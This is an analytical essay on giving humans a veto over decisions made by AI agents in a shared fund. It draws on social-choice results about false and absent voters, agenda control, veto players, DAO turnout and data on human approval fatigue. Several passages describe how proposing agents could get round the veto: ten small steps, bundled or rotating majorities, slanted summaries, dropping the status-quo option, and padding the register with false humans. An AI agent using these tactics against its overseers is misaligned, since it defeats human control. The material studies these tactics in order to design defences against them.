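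This argument applies only to the veto. A group can let members delegate all their ordinary votes and still require them to make any objection themselves. It could also give personal agents the smaller power of extending the objection window. If eleven agents objected, the window might stay open for another five days, and the payment would fail only if eleven people then confirmed. Members would have to read only the proposals their agents had flagged. The group should limit each proposal to one extension, or the agents could hold up a payment indefinitely. Members relying on their agents would still miss a flaw that every agent missed, so they would need the right to object without an agent's prompting.

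### Objecting on an agent's advice

Even a perfect human-present system will accept an objection that was an agent's idea. For example, a member's assistant reads proposal 57, warns that the contractor looks unreliable and recommends a veto. The member glances at the device and presses the button, and every check succeeds because the person did act.

The fund has no good reason to reject this objection. People have always voted on the advice of newspapers, unions and friends, and nobody could build a device to detect where an opinion came from. The member also saw the fund's own description of the payment and had the chance to refuse, which they would have lost by delegating.

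Sixteen such objections may still reflect less independent thought than they appear to, particularly if all sixteen members asked the same assistant. An assistant can also advise against a veto, and if the member follows that advice, the system has no objection to check. The fund can't tell from signatures how often people simply defer to such advice. It can, however, show the original proposal on the device's screen next to any summary, and encourage members to use an assistant that runs on a different model from the agents whose decision they are checking.

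## How many false humans and absent voters a veto can bear

Every method of enrolling humans lets in some false ones, and some of the real people on the register won't vote. How many of both a group can tolerate depends on what it wants from its voting rule. If the rule must always respect the wishes of most real people, more than half of the register must be real people who vote, even when there are no false humans. A veto in a separate chamber of humans can work with much lower turnout, because a minority can use it.

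### Keeping the status quo on the ballot

The main results on this subject treat the status quo differently from every other option. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the option of leaving things as they are. A yes-or-no vote always includes it as "no", but when people vote between several proposals, whoever writes the list can leave it out and force a change that most voters don't want.

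Shapiro and Talmon borrow an example from earlier work by Richelson. In a version for a fund, nine members choose between contractors A, B and C, and would also accept hiring nobody:

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | C, nobody, A, B |
| 3 | A, nobody, B, C |
| 2 | B, nobody, C, A |

If the ballot lists only the contractors, C wins with four votes, although five of the nine members would rather hire nobody than C. Most members would also rather hire nobody than A or B. Agents that write the proposals could exploit this by leaving the option to hire nobody off the ballot.

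To remedy this, Shapiro and Talmon discard any option that most voters like less than the status quo. That removes all three contractors, so the fund hires nobody. If several options survive and none of them beats all the others, their most cautious rule also keeps the status quo.

### Safety and liveness with absent voters

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) uses the status quo to define safety and liveness, but assumes that everybody votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption.

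In the model, a share σ (sigma) of the credentials on the register belongs to false humans, and a share μ (mu) belongs to real people who don't vote. The members choose between one proposal and the status quo, and the program that counts the votes can't identify the false credentials. A rule is safe if a proposal passes only when more than half of all real people, including those who don't vote, want it. It is live if the real people who vote can pass any proposal they all support, even when every false human votes against it.

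Raising the number of votes a proposal needs makes the rule safer but also makes it easier for false humans to block a change. Meir and colleagues adjust this tradeoff by adding virtual votes for the status quo. The number of virtual votes is τ (tau) times the number of votes cast, and the proposal needs a majority of the combined total. If τ is 0.5, for example, a proposal needs more than 75% of the votes cast.

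Suppose a register has 100 credentials, with σ = 0.15 and μ = 0.20. Of these, 15 belong to false humans, 20 to real people who don't vote, and 65 to real people who do, so the program receives 80 votes.

There are 85 real people, so 42 of them are not a majority. If those 42 and all 15 false humans vote yes, the proposal gets 57 votes, and a safe rule must reject it. If all 65 real voters vote yes and the false humans vote no, the proposal gets 65 votes, and a live rule must accept it.

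Any τ of at least 0.4375 and below 0.625 achieves this. At 0.4375, the rule adds 35 virtual votes, and a proposal needs 58 of the combined 115. At 0.625, the rule adds 50 virtual votes, and the 65 real voters only tie with the 15 false humans and the virtual votes. The status quo wins ties, so 0.625 is just too high.

### The limit on any rule

The general condition comes from the same two cases. For safety, the rule must reject a proposal that has the support of half the real people, (1 − σ)/2, and all the false humans, σ. Together they make up (1 + σ)/2 of the register. For liveness, it must accept a proposal with the votes of all the real people who turn up, 1 − σ − μ. It can do both only if

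(1 + σ)/2 < 1 − σ − μ

which simplifies to

3σ + 2μ < 1

When this holds, the values of τ that work are

(1 + σ)/(1 − μ) − 1 ≤ τ < 2(1 − σ − μ)/(1 − μ) − 1

Put another way, the real people who vote must outnumber the absent people plus twice the false humans. In the example, 65 is more than 20 + 30.

Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can do better. The reason is easiest to see on a register with twenty false humans and twenty absent people, where 3σ + 2μ is exactly 1:

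| | If the change has united support | If only half the people want it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false humans | All vote no | All vote yes |
| 60 real people who vote | All vote yes | 40 yes, 20 no |
| 20 real people who don't vote | Any opinion | All opposed |
| Votes the program receives | 60 yes, 20 no | 60 yes, 20 no |
| Result required | Pass, for liveness | Fail, for safety |

The program receives the same votes in both cases, so it must give the same result, which is wrong in one of them. No other way of counting can fix this, because the program has no information about who cast the votes.

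Meir and colleagues give this mix of 20% false humans and 20% absent people as an example that a rule can handle, along with a mix of 10% and 35%. Both mixes narrowly fail the paper's own condition, because the sum that must be below 1 is exactly 1. A safe and live rule exists for 19% false humans and 20% absent people.

At full turnout, the limit is one third false humans. Above that, Shahaf and colleagues point out, the false humans can block any change themselves. The 23 operators that Ohlhaver and colleagues found in Idena exceeded this limit, controlling at least 40% of the accounts. If those accounts had all voted together, no rule would have been both safe and live. But at full turnout with fewer than 10% false humans, a proposal never needs more than about 61% of real people to pass.

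A group over the limit has to give up one of the guarantees. Suppose 20 of 100 credentials belong to false humans and 40 to absent people. To let the 40 real people who vote make changes against the false humans' votes, the rule must accept a result of 40 to 20. But then a proposal could also pass with 20 false votes and only 20 real ones, even if the other 60 people, 40 of them absent, oppose it. If the group chooses safety instead, it keeps the status quo even when all 40 real people who vote want to change it.

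### If people stay away at random

The condition is strict partly because it assumes the worst about absent people, namely that they all oppose the proposal. They might instead have much the same views as the people who vote. In that case, Meir and colleagues show, the condition falls to

3σ + μ < 1

The real people who vote now need only outnumber the false humans by more than two to one. In the example with fifteen false humans and twenty absent people, the lowest safe τ drops from 0.4375 to 0.1875. The new value adds fifteen virtual votes, one to cancel each false human. In a finite group this safety is very likely but not certain, because the voters might by chance be an unusual sample. The risk shrinks quickly as more people vote.

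| False humans on the register | Absent people the rule can bear, at worst | If people stay away at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 50% | Under 100% |
| 5% | Under 42.5% | Under 85% |
| 10% | Under 35% | Under 70% |
| 20% | Under 20% | Under 40% |
| 30% | Under 5% | Under 10% |
| One third or more | No rule works | No rule works |

Absence is closer to random in some votes than in others. Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, cites research suggesting that higher turnout would probably not have changed the results of Swiss referendums. Meir also cites evidence that some age, racial and income groups vote much more than others when residents decide how to spend a city budget. In a group with AI agents, the people who trust the agents most may be the least likely to vote. A group should therefore rely on the weaker condition only if it has asked some of its non-voters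 what they think.

Delegation can also reduce the effect of absence. If every absent person hands their vote to a voter who agrees with them, a yes-or-no vote works as if everybody had voted, and the limit on false humans returns to one third. Meir warns that this may work less well in practice, because in experiments so many people delegated that the results were worse than when people could only vote or abstain. Meir is also wary of computers that learn people's preferences and vote on their behalf, at least on matters such as budgets, where taking part has a value of its own.

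### Estimating the number of false humans

To choose τ, a group needs to know σ and μ. It can measure μ fairly well by comparing the votes with the register. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating σ by investigating a random sample of voters. If the group checks 150 credentials and finds a real person behind each one, it can be about 95% confident that false humans make up less than 2% of the register.

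The investigation has to be more reliable than the enrolment check that let the false humans in. In 2019, Shahaf and colleagues gave the example of investigating a voter by looking at their Facebook profile, which an AI model can now fabricate. Investigators checking a sample of voters would also miss rented credentials if they confirmed only that each credential belonged to a real person.

Meir and colleagues note that overestimating the number of false humans always makes the rule safer. It can also stop the rule from being live. In the example with fifteen false humans, a group that feared there were thirty would set τ at 0.625 or more, and the 65 real voters could then never change anything.

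### Votes with more than two outcomes

False humans can do more damage when a vote offers several changes. Suppose a register lists 100 voters, 21 of them false humans, and everybody votes. Forty real people want to pay a contractor half the fee, and 39 want to pay all of it. The false humans join the 39, so full payment wins by 60 to 40. Adding virtual votes to the status quo doesn't solve this, because enough of them to stop full payment would also stop a proposal that every real person supported. Meir and colleagues instead require the winning option to get a fixed supermajority of all votes. If the threshold is 65%, neither payment passes, and the fund keeps its money. This rule has the same limit, 3σ + 2μ < 1, however many options there are.

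A group choosing a number, such as the cap on payments, can move it part of the way. Suppose the cap is $20,000 and nine real people vote for 20, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 40 and 50 thousand dollars. The middle vote is $30,000. Two false humans who each vote for $500,000 would raise it to $35,000. The rule of Shahaf and colleagues discards as many of the most extreme votes as there could be false humans, then takes the middle of the rest. Here it discards the top two, and the middle vote is $30,000 again. If everyone votes and fewer than a third of them are false humans, this rule never moves the number further from its current value than most real people want.

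### A separate chamber for humans

These limits rule out a single vote in which people and agents have equal weight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. If each agent and each of those people had one vote, the agents would hold 99% of the votes.

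A separate chamber for people, as Vela Network proposes, would exclude openly declared agents but would not solve the problem of false humans or absent voters. Few online groups could meet even the weaker condition. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) found that in the median DAO, the number of addresses voting on recent proposals was about 3.2% of the number of registered delegates.

A veto can work at lower turnout because people need only enough objections to block a proposal, not a majority. The conditions for this are an original calculation, not a result from Meir and colleagues. Let θ (theta) be the share of all credentials that must object, t the turnout among real people, and q the share of those voters who object. False humans can't trigger the veto by themselves if

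θ > σ

Real people can trigger it without help if

(1 − σ)tq ≥ θ

Suppose a register has 1,000 credentials, 2% of which belong to false humans. If 30% of the 980 real people vote and 60% of those voters object, there are about 176 real objections. The 20 false humans alone can't reach a threshold above 2% of the register, while the real objectors can reach any threshold up to 17.6%. A threshold of 10% would leave a comfortable margin on both sides. A majority of the register would be impossible to reach, because fewer than 300 real people vote.

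Now suppose that 5% of the credentials belong to false humans and turnout is 6.3%, the average that *Slaying the Dragon* cites for DAOs. About 60 of the 950 real people vote, and 80% of them, or 48, object. The 50 false humans can reach any threshold that the real people can, so no value of θ works. The group would need either fewer false humans or more voters. At 10% turnout, for instance, 76 real people would object, and a threshold of 6% or 7% would work.

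The chamber needs real objectors to outnumber false humans, which is a much easier condition to meet than the one Meir and colleagues proved. This doesn't contradict their proof, because the veto guarantees less. At a threshold of 10%, a hundred people can block a payment that the other 880 want. If most people oppose a payment but too few of them vote, the payment still goes out.

False humans can also help a few real objectors reach the veto threshold. If the threshold is 21 objections and 20 false humans object, one real person can complete the veto. For a veto to require objections from at least a share m of real people, the group has to set θ at σ + m(1 − σ) or higher. With 2% false humans and m at 5%, the threshold is at least 6.9%, or 69 objections.

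### A veto by majority of votes cast

A group might instead let members vote for or against a veto and require a majority of the votes cast. This seems fairer to people who support the payment, but it also lets false humans vote against the objectors.

In the chamber with 2% false humans and 30% turnout, the veto succeeds. About 176 people vote for it, while 118 people and 20 false humans vote against. In the chamber with 5% false humans and 6.3% turnout, 48 people vote for the veto and 12 vote against, but 50 false humans bring the votes against to 62. The veto fails even though four out of five real voters supported it.

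Under this rule, the objectors must outnumber the real supporters and the false humans combined:

(1 − σ)t(2q − 1) > σ

The rule also makes it easy to block routine payments. If only ten people vote against the veto, twenty false humans can pass it. Setting a minimum number of objections above σ would prevent false humans from blocking payments alone, but they could still outvote real objectors.

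### A randomly drawn panel

A group with low turnout could instead draw a small panel from the register for each proposal and let a majority of the panel cast the veto. Meir argues that people are much more likely to vote when they are among only a few who decide. But a very small panel is unreliable even without false humans. If 60% of people support one side, a majority of three people drawn at random will favor the other side about 35% of the time.

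For a panel of seven drawn from a large register, the number of seats held by false humans follows the binomial distribution, which Gaži, Kiayias and Russell use as a standard model for committees with some corrupt members. If false humans make up 16% of the register, the chance that they hold exactly k seats is

C(7, k) × 0.16^k × 0.84^(7 − k)

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of seven. The chances for four, five, six and seven seats add up to about 1.5%.

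A 1.5% chance that false humans control a panel is low for one decision, but it adds up over many. If the group draws a new panel for each of two hundred proposals a month, false humans will control about three panels every month. If it used one panel for the whole month, they would control a panel about once in five and a half years, but that panel would decide all two hundred proposals that month. A panel of fifteen would reduce the chance to about 0.1%.

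False humans also affect panels on which they are a minority. Suppose 80% of real people oppose a payment and everyone drawn for the panel takes part. With no false humans, a panel of seven blocks the payment 97% of the time. If 16% of the register is false and none of the false humans object, the figure drops to 83%. When only 60% of real people are opposed, the same share of false humans lowers the figure from 71% to 51%.

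Even so, a panel can work where a chamber can't. With 16% false humans, 30% turnout and 60% of voters objecting, only 15.1% of the credentials in a chamber would produce a real objection. That is less than the share held by false humans, so no threshold would work. The panel's advantage depends on the people drawn replying, because silence counts as consent and an absent member has the effect of a false human who wants the payment to go through. The draw must also happen after the agents have voted, or they could wait for a favourable panel before making a proposal.

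### The cost of a wrong veto and a missed one

The inequalities give a range of workable thresholds. The best choice within that range depends on whether blocking a good proposal does more harm than letting a bad one through, and by how much. For payments, letting a bad one through usually costs more. Suppose a bad payment loses the whole $50,000, while blocking a good one delays it by a month and costs the fund $2,000. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile if it stops at least one bad payment for every 24 good ones it delays.

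Another way to see this is to ask how suspicious a person should be before objecting. If p is the chance that the payment is bad, blocking it is the better choice when

p × 50,000 > (1 − p) × 2,000

This holds for any p above about 3.8%, so a member who thinks there is a 10% chance that the contractor is a fraud should object, even though the payment is probably fine.

However, this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and false humans who can reach the threshold can block every proposal. Blocking two hundred proposals a month would cost the fund $400,000, eight times as much as the bad payment. So the threshold should stay above the highest plausible estimate of σ, even if a single wrong veto costs little.

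Keeping the status quo can also be the worse mistake. Suppose the agents find a flaw that would let a thief empty the fund, and they pass a repair. Wrongly vetoing it could lose the fund all its money, while failing to veto an unnecessary repair might do almost no harm. A group could require more objections to block urgent repairs than to block payments, but people would have to define an urgent repair in advance, or agents could call any proposal one.

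The threshold for vetoing changes to the register should be low, because a bad change that goes unvetoed can disable the veto itself. If the agents added 800 false humans to the chamber of 1,000, a 10% threshold would rise from 100 objections to 180, and the 176 objectors could no longer block anything.

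## What a veto can stop, and what it lets through

If every credential on the register belongs to a real person, everybody votes, and every objection arrives in time, the twenty people in the shared fund can block any proposal that most of them dislike. But they can't choose what the agents propose, and each refusal leaves the status quo in place. The agents can use both facts to get much of what they want.

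### One side proposes, the other can only refuse

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to a public vote. If voters reject it, a fallback that the official doesn't control takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, not with the budget they would like best. The official proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

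The shared fund works the same way. Suppose it has to decide how much to spend each month on outside auditors. All twenty people want to spend $10,000, the fund now spends $14,000, and the agents favour $4,000. Measured in thousands of dollars from the people's ideal, the people are at 0, the status quo at 4 and the agents at −6. Each side prefers whichever amount is closer to its own ideal.

The people will accept anything from −4 to 4, because it is at least as close to their ideal of 0 as the status quo is. The agents propose −4, or $6,000. The people have no reason to object, but they gain nothing, since spending is still $4,000 away from what they want. The agents were $10,000 away from their ideal and are now $2,000 away.

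If the status quo had been at 1, the people would have accepted only outcomes from −1 to 1, and the agents could have moved the outcome no further than −1.

| Spending now | What the people accept | What the agents propose |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 to $20,000 | $4,000, their ideal |
| $14,000 | $6,000 to $14,000 | $6,000 |
| $11,000 | $9,000 to $11,000 | $9,000 |
| $10,000 | Only $10,000 | Nothing |
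| $7,000 | $7,000 to $13,000 | Nothing, because they like $7,000 better than anything higher |

A veto therefore protects people only as well as the status quo serves them. In the last row, all twenty people want to raise spending to $10,000, but the agents control the agenda and won't propose it.

In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on a new one. They also found that voters can be better off if an official may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means going without the service.

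Oregon offered a way to test the model. School boards there could raise a limited sum without a vote. The limit was based on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 figure would spend more, because their voters faced a worse fallback. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing that test in 1978, so their paper establishes the logic but doesn't measure the effect.

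The model also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept, but uncertainty about this can help the side with the veto. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that a proposer who is unsure what will be vetoed may do best to offer a menu, from which the veto holder often gets their first choice. But agents may also write the summaries that people read. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that a proposer who can choose how much information to reveal gains further power over the outcome when the disagreement between the two sides is likely to be large enough.

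### Good proposals that people refuse

People who can't judge a proposal may have good reason to block it even when it would help them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which a proposer privately sees eight options and puts forward one. Each option is worth a random amount x to the proposer and 2 − x to the veto holder. On average x is 1, and about 86% of options benefit both sides. The veto holder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal.

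If the veto holder always approved proposals they couldn't evaluate, the proposer would too often pick one that benefited only itself. If they always refused, the proposer would have no reason to pick a selfish proposal, so refusing would be a mistake. In the only stable result, they approve proposals they can't evaluate about 17% of the time. The proposer then offers something good for both sides 84% of the time, yet only 34% of proposals pass.

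Both sides would do better if the proposer picked an option at random. The proposer's average gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the veto holder's from 0.10 to 1.03. More options make the distrust worse, which is a concern when agents can generate hundreds. Ali and colleagues find that a menu helps if it includes enough of the available options, but a short one can lower the chance of agreement. Helping people evaluate proposals can also benefit both sides, mainly because more good proposals then pass.

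### Ten small steps

In the simple model, nothing passes once spending is at the people's ideal, because they object to any loss. Real people don't object to small losses, if only because objecting takes time. Suppose the fund spends $10,000 on auditors, the agents now favour spending nothing, and people object only to a loss greater than 1, measured from the current position.

The agents propose $9,000. The loss is exactly 1, so nobody objects, and $9,000 becomes the new status quo. The agents then propose $8,000. After ten steps, the outcome has moved by 10 and the fund has no auditors, though nobody has objected. A single proposal to dismiss the auditors would have drawn twenty objections.

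Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each one seems to serve them well. Shared mistakes or a habit of approving cuts would produce this result even if the agents had no plan.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, warning that people could lose their influence through incremental AI development, without any single transformative advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People with a veto could interrupt that progress, but only if they reacted to the total change as well as the latest step.

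### Counting from a fixed point

One remedy is to measure every proposal against a fixed baseline. If people compare each figure with $10,000 instead of last month's spending, they will accept the cut to $9,000 and object to $8,000, so their total loss can't exceed 1. The fund's program could print the running total on each notice, or require human approval for any figure more than $1,000 from the baseline.

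It is harder to choose a good baseline. AI researchers met this problem when they tried to discourage agents from causing side effects by penalizing changes to their surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several baselines in small simulated worlds:

| Change measured from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent blocks changes it didn't cause, such as by taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
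| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent earns its reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back |
| What would have happened without the latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects unless the designer adds a forecast of them |

An ordinary veto resembles the last of these, since people judge one proposal at a time. A fixed baseline resembles the first and has a similar drawback, because it treats changes in the outside world as departures. If auditors' fees rise by 5% a year, work that costs $10,000 today will cost about $16,300 in ten years. Against a fixed baseline of $10,000, a budget that kept up with fees would look like a large increase, while a budget that stayed at $10,000 would show no change even though it bought 39% less auditing.

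Oregon's formula included growth, and by 1978 it had multiplied the 1916 figures by about 37. But it also preserved the differences between districts from sixty years earlier, and many districts had a fallback of zero. The people in the fund could avoid this by voting to reset the baseline when circumstances changed. An automatic yearly reset would take less effort, but it would let the agents move spending by 1 every year.

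### Shifting majorities

So far, the twenty people have all wanted the same thing. When people's interests differ, the agents can get around a veto that requires eleven objections. Suppose a proposal takes $1,000 each from ten members, gives $500 each to the other ten, and spends the remaining $5,000 on a project the agents favour. Only ten people object, so it passes. The next proposal does the same with the two groups reversed, and it passes too. All twenty people are now $500 worse off, and the project has $10,000.

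Members might block the first proposal if they saw the second one coming, but foresight doesn't always help. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with three voters, who rank four policies as follows:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

Policy Z is in force, and the proposer ranks the policies W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. It has three rounds, and each proposal needs two of the three votes to pass. It proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass, although every voter prefers Z to W. The voters foresee this outcome but approve Y because rejecting it would lead to X instead, which two of them like even less than W.

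Given enough rounds, the proposer can always get its favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that the proposer and a majority both prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds when a decision covers three or more separate issues, or when a proposal can include payments to voters. Agents therefore gain by bundling issues. A fixed deadline also helps them, because a proposer has much less power when voters can reopen a decision indefinitely.

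The group could limit each proposal to one subject, or let people strike out part of a bundle. Another defence is to let a single person block a change. Voter 1, who likes Z best, would then have kept Z in force.

### More holders of a veto

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a "veto player" as any person or body whose agreement a change requires. The possible changes are those that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink this set but can't enlarge it.

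In the auditing example, with spending at $14,000, the set shrinks like this:

| Who must agree | What they all accept | What the agents propose |
|---|---|---|
| The agents alone | $0 to $14,000 | $4,000 |
| The agents and the people | $6,000 to $14,000 | $6,000 |
| Also the fund's donors, who want $12,000 | $10,000 to $14,000 | $10,000 |
| Also a regulator, who wants $15,000 | Only $14,000 | Nothing |

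With the donors' veto, the people happen to get exactly what they want. The regulator's veto then stops all change, even though the other three sides all want to spend less. The proposer's advantage shrinks along with the set of proposals that can pass, as *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) argues about governments.

A new veto can also be redundant. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others blocks nothing new. Once the donors have a veto, the agents can't go below $10,000 whether or not the people have one too. A group should check for this before it spends money on verifying humans, although the human veto could still matter on other issues or if the donors changed their minds.

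The history of the European Union fits the theory. Until 1987, each national government could in practice block a law. The Single European Act then allowed large majorities to decide many questions. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. Governments also badly wanted a single market at the time, so the voting rule may not have been the only cause.

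### When a minority obstructs everyone

If four of the twenty people can cast the veto, they can stop a change that the other sixteen and all eighty agents want. They can also demand favours in return for letting it through. In the United States Senate, ending a filibuster takes three fifths of the members, so 41 of the 100 can hold up a bill that the rest support.

Whether veto players' resistance to change is a fault depends on what they are protecting. Tsebelis takes no side between stability and change. He notes that stability is welcome when it preserves civil rights but not when it preserves rule by a small minority. Many veto players can keep a country's deficits as they began, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

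Tsebelis argues that deadlock also gives judges and officials more independence, because politicians can't agree to overrule them. In the shared fund, the agents interpret and carry out the existing rules day to day, so a veto that blocks every new rule could leave them with more discretion.

The fund could separate the power to pause a decision from the power to stop it. Four people could suspend a payment, and all twenty would then vote on whether to make it. This would protect a minority that has noticed something the others missed, but a determined group of four could still delay every payment. The fund would need to limit how often the same people could suspend payments.

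### Harm from doing nothing

A veto can't prevent harm that comes from leaving things as they are. If the auditors find a flaw that lets thieves drain the fund, and the agents never propose a repair, people can't use their veto to get it fixed. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same point about AI systems that treat inaction as safe. A cleaning robot can usually stop without causing harm, but a system driving a car on a highway can't.

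Inaction can also strengthen the agents' position. Suppose the $14,000 auditing contract ends in December and nobody renews it. The fallback is then no auditing, and the people would accept anything from $0 to $20,000. The agents can now get the $4,000 they wanted, whereas the best they could get while the contract ran was $6,000.

Expiry dates therefore carry a risk, although they do stop an arrangement from continuing just because nobody challenges it, as the two-year limit on the ENS council's power does. Romer and Rosenthal criticized bills in the 1970s that would have made Congress review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. They warned that an agency could use the threat of closure to win a larger budget, especially if overworked committees reviewed it carelessly. For important services, they recommended a fallback above zero.

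The fund could follow this advice by continuing the audits at $10,000 whenever there is no agreement on a new figure. The people would then reject any lower figure the agents proposed. An agent's permission to spend money could expire, as long as people could manage without that agent for a while. If they couldn't, they would have to renew the permission on almost any terms.

### Letting people propose

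A more direct remedy is to let people make proposals. In AgentCity, only agents can do so, because they write the laws while humans only judge. With spending at $14,000 a month, the people would propose $10,000. The agents would accept if their only alternative was the status quo, because $10,000 is closer to their ideal than $14,000. Under the agents' proposal, the fund would have spent $6,000, so the right to propose changes spending by $4,000 a month.

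The veto doesn't help when the agents prefer the status quo. If the fund now spends $7,000, the agents will vote down any increase, and people can raise spending only if they can pass a proposal without the agents' votes. That power is much larger than a veto, so the group would again face the stricter limits on false humans and absent voters that Meir and colleagues proved.

The people would also have to decide which of them may make proposals. Tsebelis points out that in a referendum, much of the power belongs to whoever writes the question. Where citizens can force a vote by collecting signatures, paid collectors give an advantage to wealthy groups with extreme aims. Relying on volunteers favours questions that many people care about, though a divided public may still have to choose between two extremes. Hug and Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players and Referendums Around the World*, compared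 the rules of many countries and concluded that existing studies largely support this kind of analysis.

In the shared fund, three human-present signatures might be enough to force a vote.

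## Whether people use the veto, in time and with judgment

To help block the $50,000 payment, each of the twenty people has to open the notice, understand what is wrong with the payment, be willing to disagree with eighty agents, and send an objection before the window closes. Some people will drop out at each step. If 80% get through each one, only 41% get through all four. The sixteen members who oppose the payment would then send six or seven objections on average, well short of the eleven needed. To average eleven, about 91% of them would have to get through each step.

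No study appears to have measured all four steps for a human-only veto. The closest evidence comes from DAO votes, a small trial at MIT, and programmers who supervise coding agents.

### Turning up

Most votes in DAOs go unused. *Centralised Governance in Decentralised Organisations* (2025) found that an average of 6.3% of eligible votes were cast on each proposal, the same figure that *Slaying the Dragon* cites. The median was only 2.2%, while turnout at traditional firms reaches 70% to 80%. Because votes come with tokens, the share of members who vote is even smaller if large holders vote more often than small ones.

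Voting power was also concentrated, with the top tenth of voters holding 76.2% of it and the largest single voter holding 37.5% on average. A human-only veto with one vote per person removes that concentration, but it doesn't raise turnout and may lower it, because somebody with 37.5% of the votes has a much stronger reason to vote than somebody with one vote in a thousand.

At average turnout, Taiko DAO's 10% veto threshold would not be met even if every vote opposed the proposal. But turnout varies widely, and the highest in the study was 99.4%. Many people might vote to stop a theft, but someone would first have to notice it among the routine proposals.

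### A human window that stayed mostly empty

In Monolith, a project at the MIT Media Lab, AI agents vote on a question first, and people then see the outcome and have a window in which they can vote to shift it. The lab's *How the Human Window Works* explains that anyone with an invitation code can take part, putting up to 95% of their vote toward trusting the machines and dividing the rest among the options. When the window closes, the agents see how many people voted and may pass some of their own votes to the people as a group before the program calculates the final result.

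This gives people influence but not a veto. The only round with a human voter asked which improvement would best help Monolith produce attention-grabbing decisions. According to the MIT Media Lab's record of the round, two agents backed a system for learning from audience engagement, and a third agent timed out. The human voter preferred a public feed of topics. The agents' choice won by 2.57 votes to 0.43.

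The person had put 43% of their vote on the public feed, 29% on the agents' choice and 29% on trusting the machines, which also counted toward the agents' choice. Even if they had put everything on the feed, they would have lost two votes to one. A veto would have let them stop the decision, if one objection were enough.

In early September 2026, MIT Media Lab's *Who Governs* page listed sixteen decided rounds. Only one had a human window, and none of the outcomes changed. The page put people's share of the decisions' origin at 33%, but that appears to be their share in the only round where somebody voted. Averaged over all sixteen rounds, it would be about 2%.

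A trial this small shows very little. One window in which the result didn't change is statistically compatible with people changing it anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. Voters needed an invitation, and they had little at stake. MIT Media Lab's *Launch Risk Posture* round had no human ballots and concerned a fictional cooperative that wanted to add file sharing. People might behave differently if their own money were in the fund.

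### What an unused veto means

There appears to be no public tally of how often Optimism's Citizens' House or Lido's depositors have blocked a decision. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because a veto can go unused either when it works well or when everybody ignores it.

An absence of vetoes can mean that the threat of a veto is working or that people aren't reading the notices. In the shared fund, the agents want to spend $4,000 a month on auditing, and the people will accept nothing below $6,000. If the agents expect people to read the notice, they propose $6,000 and nobody objects. If they have learned that people don't read notices, they propose $4,000 and again nobody objects. Neither case produces a veto, but in the first the threat of one adds $2,000 a month to the auditing budget.

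A group can't tell from completed vetoes alone whether the veto is deterring agents or members are neglecting it. It can also count how many members opened each notice, how many objections fell short of the threshold, and how often agents softened a proposal after the first objections. When Lido's depositors lock up tokens to object, they leave a record even if they never lock up enough to delay a decision.

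A more direct test is to plant a few proposals that members ought to reject. The program would never carry them out, but members wouldn't know which ones were planted. If no one objects to a planted payment to a nonexistent contractor, the group knows that members are neglecting the veto.

### Understanding and disagreeing

Anthropic has run something close to that test on people who supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", where people stop looking closely at what they approve.

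Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The share of dangerous commands that reviewers block is more informative. According to the developer site Hyrax, testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat.

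Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the comparison to support making the classifier the default reviewer on several plans. Testers with nothing at stake may also tire faster than people protecting their own files. Still, the gap is large, and it weakens any case for the veto that assumes people are better at spotting danger. The case has to rest partly on what people want, which a classifier for dangerous commands doesn't measure.

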